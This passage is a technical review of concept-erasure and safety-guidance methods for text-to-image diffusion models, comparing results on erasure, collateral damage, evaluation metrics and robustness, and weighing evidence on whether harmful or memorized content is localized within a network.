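Suppose an embedding is $(2, 1)$, the target's direction is $(1, 0)$ and the neighbours' direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, removing the target's part, $(2, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$. The projection of $(2, 0)$ onto the neighbours' direction is $(0.72, 0.96)$, and adding it back gives $(0.72, 1.96)$. This preserves some of the information needed for the neighbours, but it also restores 0.72 of the original 2 in the target's direction.

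Two local stages deal with what remains. At each denoising step, NLCE does a trial run of the network to find image positions that still attend to the target. It weakens the attention there and, where the signal is strong, sets the features to zero. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes LACE, a method with the same aim and almost the same three stages.

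The hardest test erased ten dog breeds at once. The table shows how often a classifier still recognized those breeds and the remaining ones, and the time per picture. GLoCE is the region-based method with a gate at each position.

| Method | Erased breeds still recognized | Other breeds recognized | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 24.8% | 35.6% | 2.2 |
| ESD-u | 19.2% | 27.2% | 2.2 |
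| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 2.0% | 19.5% | 2.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.4 |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% | 4.1 |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% | 5.0 |

UCE and RECE removed the ten breeds but ruined most of the other breeds. GLoCE did little damage because it erased little. NLCE best balanced erasing the ten breeds with preserving the others, although more than a quarter of its pictures still showed the breed it was meant to erase.

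NLCE's accuracy on the remaining breeds was higher after it erased ten breeds (91.9 percent) than after it erased only one, the Bluetick (75.9 percent). The likely reason is that, with several targets, NLCE checks the prompt for erased concepts and applies only the matching edits, so a prompt for another breed may get no edit at all. In a separate test, changing $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1.2 left accuracy on the other breeds at exactly 91.9 percent, which supports this explanation. Much of NLCE's lead over UCE and RECE, which change the weights for every prompt, could come from this check rather than from the protection of neighbouring concepts.

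NLCE also depends on finding neighbours that are related in meaning. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned names with similar spellings, such as Chumlee and Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. When the breed was entered as "Chow (Dog Breed)", NLCE returned other breeds, including the Pomeranian and the Bernese Mountain Dog.

Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded against NLCE 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent against UCE and 13.4 percent against RECE. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some nudity can remain at balanced settings and that stronger settings lower image quality.

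Erasing an object can also move its attributes to another object, as with the blue plant that appeared after "couch" was erased. With RECE, Saha and colleagues found the requested attribute on the erased object in about 24 percent of cases and on an object that should have stayed unchanged in about 57 percent. The rate for the wrong object was above 50 percent for every edited model.

### When a ruined picture counts as safe

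RECE's low attack success rate looks less impressive when you look closely at its pictures. A detector such as NudeNet checks only whether a picture contains nudity. If safeguard A turns 100 nudity prompts into 95 clothed people and 5 nudes, and safeguard B turns all 100 into coloured noise, the detector flags five of A's pictures and none of B's, so B scores better.

In a test of S-GRACE, Yin and colleagues removed the part of its training objective that preserves other content, and attack success fell from 12.7 percent to zero. But the resulting model, which they call "trivially robust", could no longer produce coherent pictures, so its FID on everyday captions rose from 15.0 to 87.3.

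Kil and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model sort pictures into four classes. For nudity, these are:

- Safe: a person with the genitals, chest and buttocks covered.
- Partial: some exposure, such as a swimsuit, lingerie or a topless figure.
- Full: clear and explicit nudity.
- Not relevant: no person in the picture.

The safety rate counts safe and partial pictures as successes. The table compares this scoring with NudeNet's classification of the same pictures, using 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell. SAFREE filters unsafe meaning out of the prompt.

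| Method | Safety rate | Full violation | Not relevant | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 63.3% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| EBSG | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.4% |

By NudeNet's count, RECE ties with SAFREE and beats EBSG. But 45.6 percent of RECE's pictures contained no person, so they weren't safe versions of what the user requested. Some may be well-formed pictures of something else, because this category includes both irrelevant scenes and visual noise.

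The usual quality tests would largely miss this problem because they use harmless captions. On such captions, RECE's CLIP score was 0.255, not far below the unguarded model's 0.268.

To check the vision-language model, 20 people classified 400 pictures from the unguarded model, SAFREE and EBSG, and 328 pictures received at least three votes. The vision-language model matched the majority's exact class for 62.2 percent of these. Agreement rose to 82.6 percent when safe and partial counted as one class, ranging from 70.0 percent for harassment to 93.0 percent for sexual content.

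The model was most reliable at spotting irrelevant pictures. People agreed with all 79 of its "not relevant" labels, and it missed only four other irrelevant pictures. This supports the finding about RECE, although the check didn't include any of RECE's pictures. The model was much too strict about full violations. It missed only two, but people agreed with only 32 of the 85 it reported.

The four classes show whether a picture belongs to the right general subject, but not whether it matches the prompt. If a request for a nude woman on a beach produced a clothed man in an office, the picture would count as safe. A study of side effects would therefore also need to measure how much of the harmless part of the request the picture kept.

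### False alarms on art and medicine

A safeguard can also change pictures that did not need changing. The four-class scoring avoids NudeNet's false alarms on swimwear, but it makes no exception for a picture's purpose, so a painted nude or a medical illustration with clear anatomy would count as a full violation. The instructions for shocking content, by contrast, treat routine medical scenes as safe.

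Region masks don't solve this problem, because an accurate mask would cover the body in a life drawing just as it would in pornography. Detect-and-Guide would probably cover up artistic nudes by design, since its developers trained its detector on nudity in paintings and sculptures as well as photographs.

It isn't known how often these safeguards wrongly change artistic or medical images. The standard test uses everyday captions, which rarely describe nudes or wounds, and Kil and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on art or medicine. Before using such a safeguard in an art school or a hospital, an operator would need to run it on prompts for life drawings, anatomical diagrams and surgical scenes, and count how many pictures it changes.

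### Added computing time

Kil and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds per picture for the unguarded model, about 9 for SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion, and 14 for EBSG, all on the same graphics card.

Extra runs of the network explain only part of the delay. Safe Latent Diffusion needs 1.5 times as many runs as the unguarded model but took about 3.4 times as long. In measurements by Shi and colleagues on a faster card, it took about 2.5 times as long as ESD, which adds no work during sampling. Some of the delay therefore seems to depend on the software and hardware, and better engineering might reduce it.

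When a comparison covers only a few pictures, preparation time can make a local method look faster than it is. Shi and colleagues report that NLCE needs 480 seconds to prepare for ten concepts and ESD needs 540. They conclude that NLCE takes less time overall than every method that requires training, but their total includes only ten pictures. NLCE takes 5.0 seconds per picture and ESD takes 2.2, so ESD takes less time overall after about 21 pictures.

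## Does harmful content sit in one place in a representation?

Local interventions assume that harm has a location, which may be an image region, a token, a layer or a group of neurons. That assumption combines four premises:

1. Detection: a safeguard can recognize the harm at that place.
2. Cause: what happens at that place produces the harm.
3. Change: altering that place removes the harm.
4. Remainder: whatever the safeguard leaves alone is acceptable.

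Any of these can fail while the others hold. In a picture of a robbery, for example, a detector might recognize the gun from the robber's outstretched arm, which reveals the gun but doesn't produce it. If a safeguard suppresses the gun where it appears, later layers may generate it again to fit the arm. Even if the gun disappears, the picture still shows a robbery.

The best evidence about which parts of a model cause an output, and which parts can be edited to change it, comes from studies of facts in language models and of training images that diffusion models have memorized. In both cases, researchers know exactly which output to look for.

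### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues adapted for image models, began as a way to locate facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing results show where to edit a model. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, completed correctly.

For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence and measured how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored a few adjacent layers:

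$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after noise is added to the name. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their effect would be the share of the lost probability recovered, 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

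Next they edited the model to give a false answer, one layer at a time, mostly with a method called ROME. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, layers with a large tracing effect should also have high editing scores.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

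The result also held for methods weaker than ROME. ROME alone may not be a fair test, because its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Across five editing tasks and four methods, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Of the five tasks, erasing a fact is the closest to a safety edit. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that, like tracing itself, required the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

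Hase and colleagues argue that tracing identifies where the model carries a fact while processing a sentence, not where an edit would best change the answer. A model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what another contributes. Tracing can therefore be a good description of storage even if it is a poor guide to editing.

This defence has a drawback for safety research. If tracing and editing provide evidence on different questions, a developer can't use a successful edit to confirm that the concept was located at the edited site.

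### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested that inference. An earlier method had made a language model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could use their activity to tell true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch first repeated the comparison between the chosen heads and random ones, using the original kind of adjustment. Adjusting the chosen heads worked much better, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in them.

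They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using a fixed recipe. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the heads, but so did editing many random sets of 16. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits matched the fine-tuned model, and the classifier had rated none of those five heads highly. The first comparison had therefore measured how well the fixed recipe suited the chosen heads.

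The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but the same reasoning applies to any method that erases a concept by editing a chosen layer. A successful edit is weak evidence that the concept is located in that layer unless equally well-trained edits to other layers fail.

Tracing can also point to different layers depending on how a prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three ways of asking a model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, for which tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Results tended to fall in a similar region of the network, so tracing may identify a range of layers even if it can't identify a single one.

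Other results are more favourable to localization. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in the diffusion language models LLaDA and Dream. The correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well over a much broader range of layers than tracing indicated. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact, so a high correlation across whole layers is compatible with their result.

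### Better ways of locating a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that tracing is a poor guide but attributed this to the kind of tracing used. Tracing based only on the model's final answer tends to find the components that turn stored information into words. Editing those components can stop the model from giving the answer while leaving the information available by another route.

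They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. For athletes, they trained classifiers to read a person's sport from the model's internal activity and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Edits to these layers held up better when the team rephrased the question as multiple choice, and when it retrained the model on half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half returned. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model.

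This supports the cause and change premises if researchers understand the mechanism well enough to find the right place. But finding it took manual analysis of fairly simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Unlike those facts, nudity and cruelty have no single correct answer for a classifier to detect.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance where the information would be stored, so they didn't have to search for it. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. They could then check whether unlearning methods altered the right weights. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of editing than one from outside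 it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The best existing method scored 0.515, compared with 0.915 for an "oracle" that the team had told which weights to edit, yet it suppressed the details almost as well. The team then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and tried to extract the erased ones. The oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses, but the imprecise method protected phone numbers and driver's licences just as well as the oracle did.

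An edit made where the information is stored can therefore be more durable than one that only looks successful. But the team had built these models to store the information in a particular place. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store information so locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

### Memorized images: the case for a small location

The same dispute has arisen over images. Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions, regardless of the random starting noise. Two groups reported in 2024 that a small part of the network was responsible for this.

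*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) searched for individual neurons responsible for memorization among those that compute the values passed from text to image in the cross-attention layers. The method starts with neurons whose activity is unusual on a memorized caption. If a neuron's activity averages 0.2 on ordinary captions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an activity of 0.9 is seven standard deviations above normal. NeMo switches off such neurons until the copying stops, then switches them back on one by one to find which ones matter for the copying.

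For captions that produced exact copies of training pictures, the median number of neurons identified was four. A single neuron was enough for 28 captions, and two neurons together accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies. Switching off the identified neurons lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Copying was spread across more neurons for captions that reproduced only part of a picture, with a median of 21.

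Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked for memorized images in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 that receives a signal of 0.1 scores 0.2. From the top 1 percent, they kept the weights that scored higher than they did with an empty prompt.

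The weights selected using ten different sets of ten memorized captions overlapped strongly. Pruning the weights found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside it, which suggested that memorized images share a common subspace. The team also fine-tuned a model on 100 heavily duplicated pictures. An extraction attack recovered eight of them before pruning and none afterwards, though eight is a small number for a claim of robustness.

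### The images come back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), including several of NeMo's developers, tested both methods with inputs other than the original captions. They started from a standard set of 500 memorized captions and focused on those that produce exact copies. For each caption, they searched for a text embedding that would make the pruned model reproduce the picture. They counted a picture as copied if at least one of ten attempts passed a similarity threshold of 0.7.

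| Model and pictures | Copied with the original caption | Copied with an optimized embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorized | 98% | – |
| After pruning with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After pruning with Chavhan's method | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, not memorized | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, memorized | 100% | – |
| After pruning with NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| After pruning with Chavhan's method | 0% | 53% |

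The pruned models had learned to avoid the pictures without losing them, the same distinction that Lu and colleagues drew for erased concepts.

The row for pictures that the model had not memorized is an essential control. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the latent, so an optimized embedding could encode a picture itself instead of retrieving one from the model. For pictures the model had not memorized, the same amount of searching produced no copies, and Kowalczuk and colleagues needed more than ten times as many steps to reproduce an arbitrary picture.

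The control doesn't remove the concern entirely. Searching raised the similarity for pictures the model had not memorized from 0.17 to 0.48, so the embedding contributes something. The recovered pictures averaged 0.76 after Chavhan's pruning, only a little above the threshold, and 0.91 after NeMo, so the evidence that the pictures remained is stronger for NeMo.

### Three arguments against locality

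Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that pruning failed because memorization isn't local, and they support this in three ways.

Their first argument is that no small region of the embedding space contains all the inputs that trigger a memorized picture. They took one such picture and optimized 100 embeddings from random starting points to reproduce it. All 100 did, and the embeddings ended up further apart than they had started. A safeguard therefore can't rely on blocking the area around the picture's caption.

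That doesn't show that the picture itself is spread through the network, because many different embeddings could lead to the same place in it. The second argument is based on the network's activations. Although the 100 embeddings produced the same picture, their activations at the first denoising step differed about as much as those for captions of 100 different memorized pictures. This was true both in the layers that the pruning methods target and in other layers of the U-Net.

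The 100 runs may still have shared something small that the average distance would not show. Suppose the layer's activity in two runs is (5, 9, 0) and (5, 0, 9). These are 12.7 apart, but their first number is the same, and that number might be the one that produces the picture.

For the third argument, the team ran each pruning method separately on different triggers and measured the overlap between the selected weights, defined as the number selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either. For Chavhan's method, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, partly because the team counted a layer where NeMo selected nothing as perfect agreement. With both methods, the weights selected for different triggers of the same picture overlapped about as much as those selected for captions of different pictures.

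This is weaker evidence against a shared subspace than it seems, because even an overlap of 0.3 would be far above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1 percent of the weights. Chavhan and colleagues also reported that their method selects similar weights for different memorized pictures, and took this as evidence of a common location. The two teams may be describing the same pattern, since neither method seems to find weights specific to one picture, but both may find weights involved in many memorized pictures. Some of the overlap in Chavhan's method comes from its scoring, because a weight's score depends partly on its size, which is the same for every picture.

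Stronger pruning gives better evidence that the pictures aren't stored in a small set of weights. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used Chavhan's method to remove 10 percent of the weights instead of 1 percent, the pictures no longer returned, but the model became much worse at generating other images. Repeating NeMo on each new trigger didn't make it robust. Any set of weights large enough to remove the pictures was apparently also needed for other images, so the change and remainder premises couldn't both hold.

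### A chain with several links

Hintersdorf and colleagues had already warned that the neurons they found only trigger copying, which other parts of the network then carry out. If so, NeMo correctly identified some, but not all, of the components involved in copying.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, report that the words of a memorized caption contribute little to the copying of a training image. Most of the copying comes from the end-of-text embedding and the padding embeddings after it, which largely duplicate it. Masking part of the padding suppressed copying without lowering image quality.

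A developer can stop a model from copying a picture by changing the padding, a few cross-attention neurons or a small share of the feed-forward weights. Copying depends on each of these, so stopping it by changing one doesn't show that the picture is stored there. Wang and Veitch found the same ambiguity in language models.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues instead change every weight in the denoising network. They first use a pruned model to make substitute images that resemble the memorized one in content and style but don't copy it. They then repeatedly search for embeddings that make the model reproduce the memorized image, and train it to produce the substitutes from those embeddings. They also train on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's general ability.

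After five passes through the data, optimized embeddings recovered 2 percent of the pictures, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, optimized embeddings recovered 6 percent. ESD left 98 percent of the pictures recoverable, and SISS, a fine-tuning method designed to remove individual images, left 39 percent.

The team concludes that removal requires changes to the whole model. The comparison with pruning doesn't establish this, because their method, unlike pruning, both changes all the weights and trains against many triggers. ESD also fine-tunes the model but doesn't search for triggers, and it failed. The search may therefore matter more than the breadth of the change. Training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights didn't work, which favours the team's view, but those matrices limit the complexity of a change as well as its size. A better test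 would apply the same training to a few selected layers. The S-GRACE results suggest that such a narrow edit can work, at least against some attacks on erased concepts.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also warn against treating memorized images as concepts. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, while erasing the concept should prevent it from drawing any. Their result for memorized images therefore doesn't show that concepts such as nudity or gore are spread through a network. A concept could be more spread out because it appears in so many forms, or easier to isolate because its many examples share a direction. Developers who claim to have removed a concept should still look for other inputs that bring it back, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did for memorized images.

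### When no single part is harmful

Detection is a different problem if harm lies in how parts relate to each other, as in the picture of a child smoking. Suppose a picture of a politician and a pig is insulting when their hats match. A red or blue hat on either one is harmless by itself.

No safeguard can detect this by scoring each hat separately and adding the scores. Let the politician's hat score $a$ if red and $b$ if blue, and the pig's $c$ if red and $d$ if blue. The matching pictures must exceed a threshold $t$ and the others must not:

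$$a + c > t, \quad b + d > t, \quad a + d \le t, \quad b + c \le t$$

Adding the first two gives $a+b+c+d > 2t$, while adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d \le 2t$. Both can't be true.

Attention can overcome this limit in a neural network by letting the features at the pig's position reflect the colour of the politician's hat. A detector might then detect the insult from the features at one position, even though no single patch of the picture contains it. But changing either hat would remove the insult, so detection alone doesn't show which part to change, as with the child and the cigarette.

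A real person's likeness is easier to locate because a face occupies a definite region, and GLoCE could erase one celebrity while leaving another recognizable. Whether the likeness is harmful is harder to judge because it depends on the rest of the picture. The same face may appear in an ordinary portrait or a fabricated arrest. Even after the face is replaced, a name on a shirt or a famous setting may still identify the person. GLoCE's tests used a face classifier, so they would not detect these other clues.

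A metaphorical prompt doesn't necessarily produce a metaphorical picture. The prompts that Kil and colleagues tested avoid explicit words but tend to produce recognizable sex, violence or crime. In Stable Diffusion 3, their method, EBSG, raised the safety rate on these prompts from 26.0 to 51.0 percent. The unguarded model had a higher safety rate on the more direct I2P prompts, but EBSG's gain there was about the same, so these results don't show that local guidance fails on metaphor. Pictures that are themselves symbolic would be a better test.

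### Results by type of harm

If local methods depend on harm being in a particular place, they should work best on harm that is visible in one part of a picture. Kil and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 partly fit this. The table covers 60 I2P prompts for each type of harm. The first three columns give the safety rate, and the last two split EBSG's failures into pictures that were still harmful and pictures that had lost the subject.

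| Type of harm | No safeguard | SAFREE | EBSG | EBSG, still harmful | EBSG, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.3% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Shocking content | 15.0% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Violence | 36.7% | 73.3% | 88.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Hate | 25.0% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Harassment | 25.0% | 28.3% | 63.3% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| Self-harm | 43.3% | 36.7% | 58.3% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
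| Illegal acts | 31.7% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 38.3% |

EBSG did best on sexual content, shocking content and violence, where bare skin, gore or a weapon often occupies a definite region. It corrected about 95 percent of the unguarded model's failures on sexual content, but only 26 percent on self-harm and 22 percent on illegal acts. Some harm in the last two types is hard to see in any one region. The self-harm examples include depression and isolation, which a whole scene may express. The examples for illegal acts include pills, and a picture of a pill doesn't show whether it is legal.

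SAFREE, which doesn't use a mask, had trouble with many of the same types. It did worse than no safeguard on self-harm and gained only 3.3 points on illegal acts. These types may therefore be difficult for reasons unrelated to location, such as vague prompts or poorly chosen words for the harm.

The two lowest scores also have different explanations. For illegal acts, EBSG reduced the share of harmful pictures from 65.0 to 15.0 percent, but 38.3 percent of its pictures no longer showed the relevant subject. EBSG usually removed the harm but removed too much of the rest of the picture as well, so it was mainly the remainder premise that failed. For self-harm, 28.3 percent of the pictures were still harmful, which suggests that EBSG failed either to detect the harmful content or to change it.

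How much an edit damages content it should leave alone may depend on the model as well as the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes tests that applied the same unlearning algorithms and data to different models. Models that kept concepts more separate internally lost less of what they were supposed to retain. If a model represents drug dealing and ordinary street life with much of the same structure, even a well-placed edit could disturb both.

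Harassment and hate don't fit the prediction well. They include mockery, hostile caricature and dehumanizing memes, which depend heavily on relations between parts, yet EBSG did better on them than on self-harm or illegal acts. For harassment, the visual examples that help to draw the mask didn't improve the safety rate, which was 65.0 percent without them and 63.3 percent with them. Without the keywords, the rate fell to 40.0 percent. Harassment may have a less characteristic appearance than violence, for which the visual examples helped considerably.

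The examples supplied to the method also matter. When Kil and colleagues applied the corrections for all seven types together, the safety rate rose from 58.3 to 66.7 percent on self-harm prompts and from 46.7 to 65.0 percent on illegal acts. They suggest that corrections for one type can catch elements missing from another type's examples, such as self-harm in a violent scene. If giving the method more examples fixes a failure, the failure didn't occur because the harmful content lacked a location.

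Sampling error is also large. With 60 prompts, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between self-harm and illegal acts, but not the gap between either of them and sexual content. Kil and colleagues also used different settings for each type, with a correction strength of 20 for sexual content, 25 for illegal acts and 7.5 for self-harm.

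Most importantly, the EBSG experiments didn't measure whether the masks covered the harmful regions. To test the location explanation, researchers could ask several people to outline whatever makes each picture harmful. If the explanation is right, EBSG should fail most often on pictures where people disagree about the outline, even among pictures with the same type of harm.
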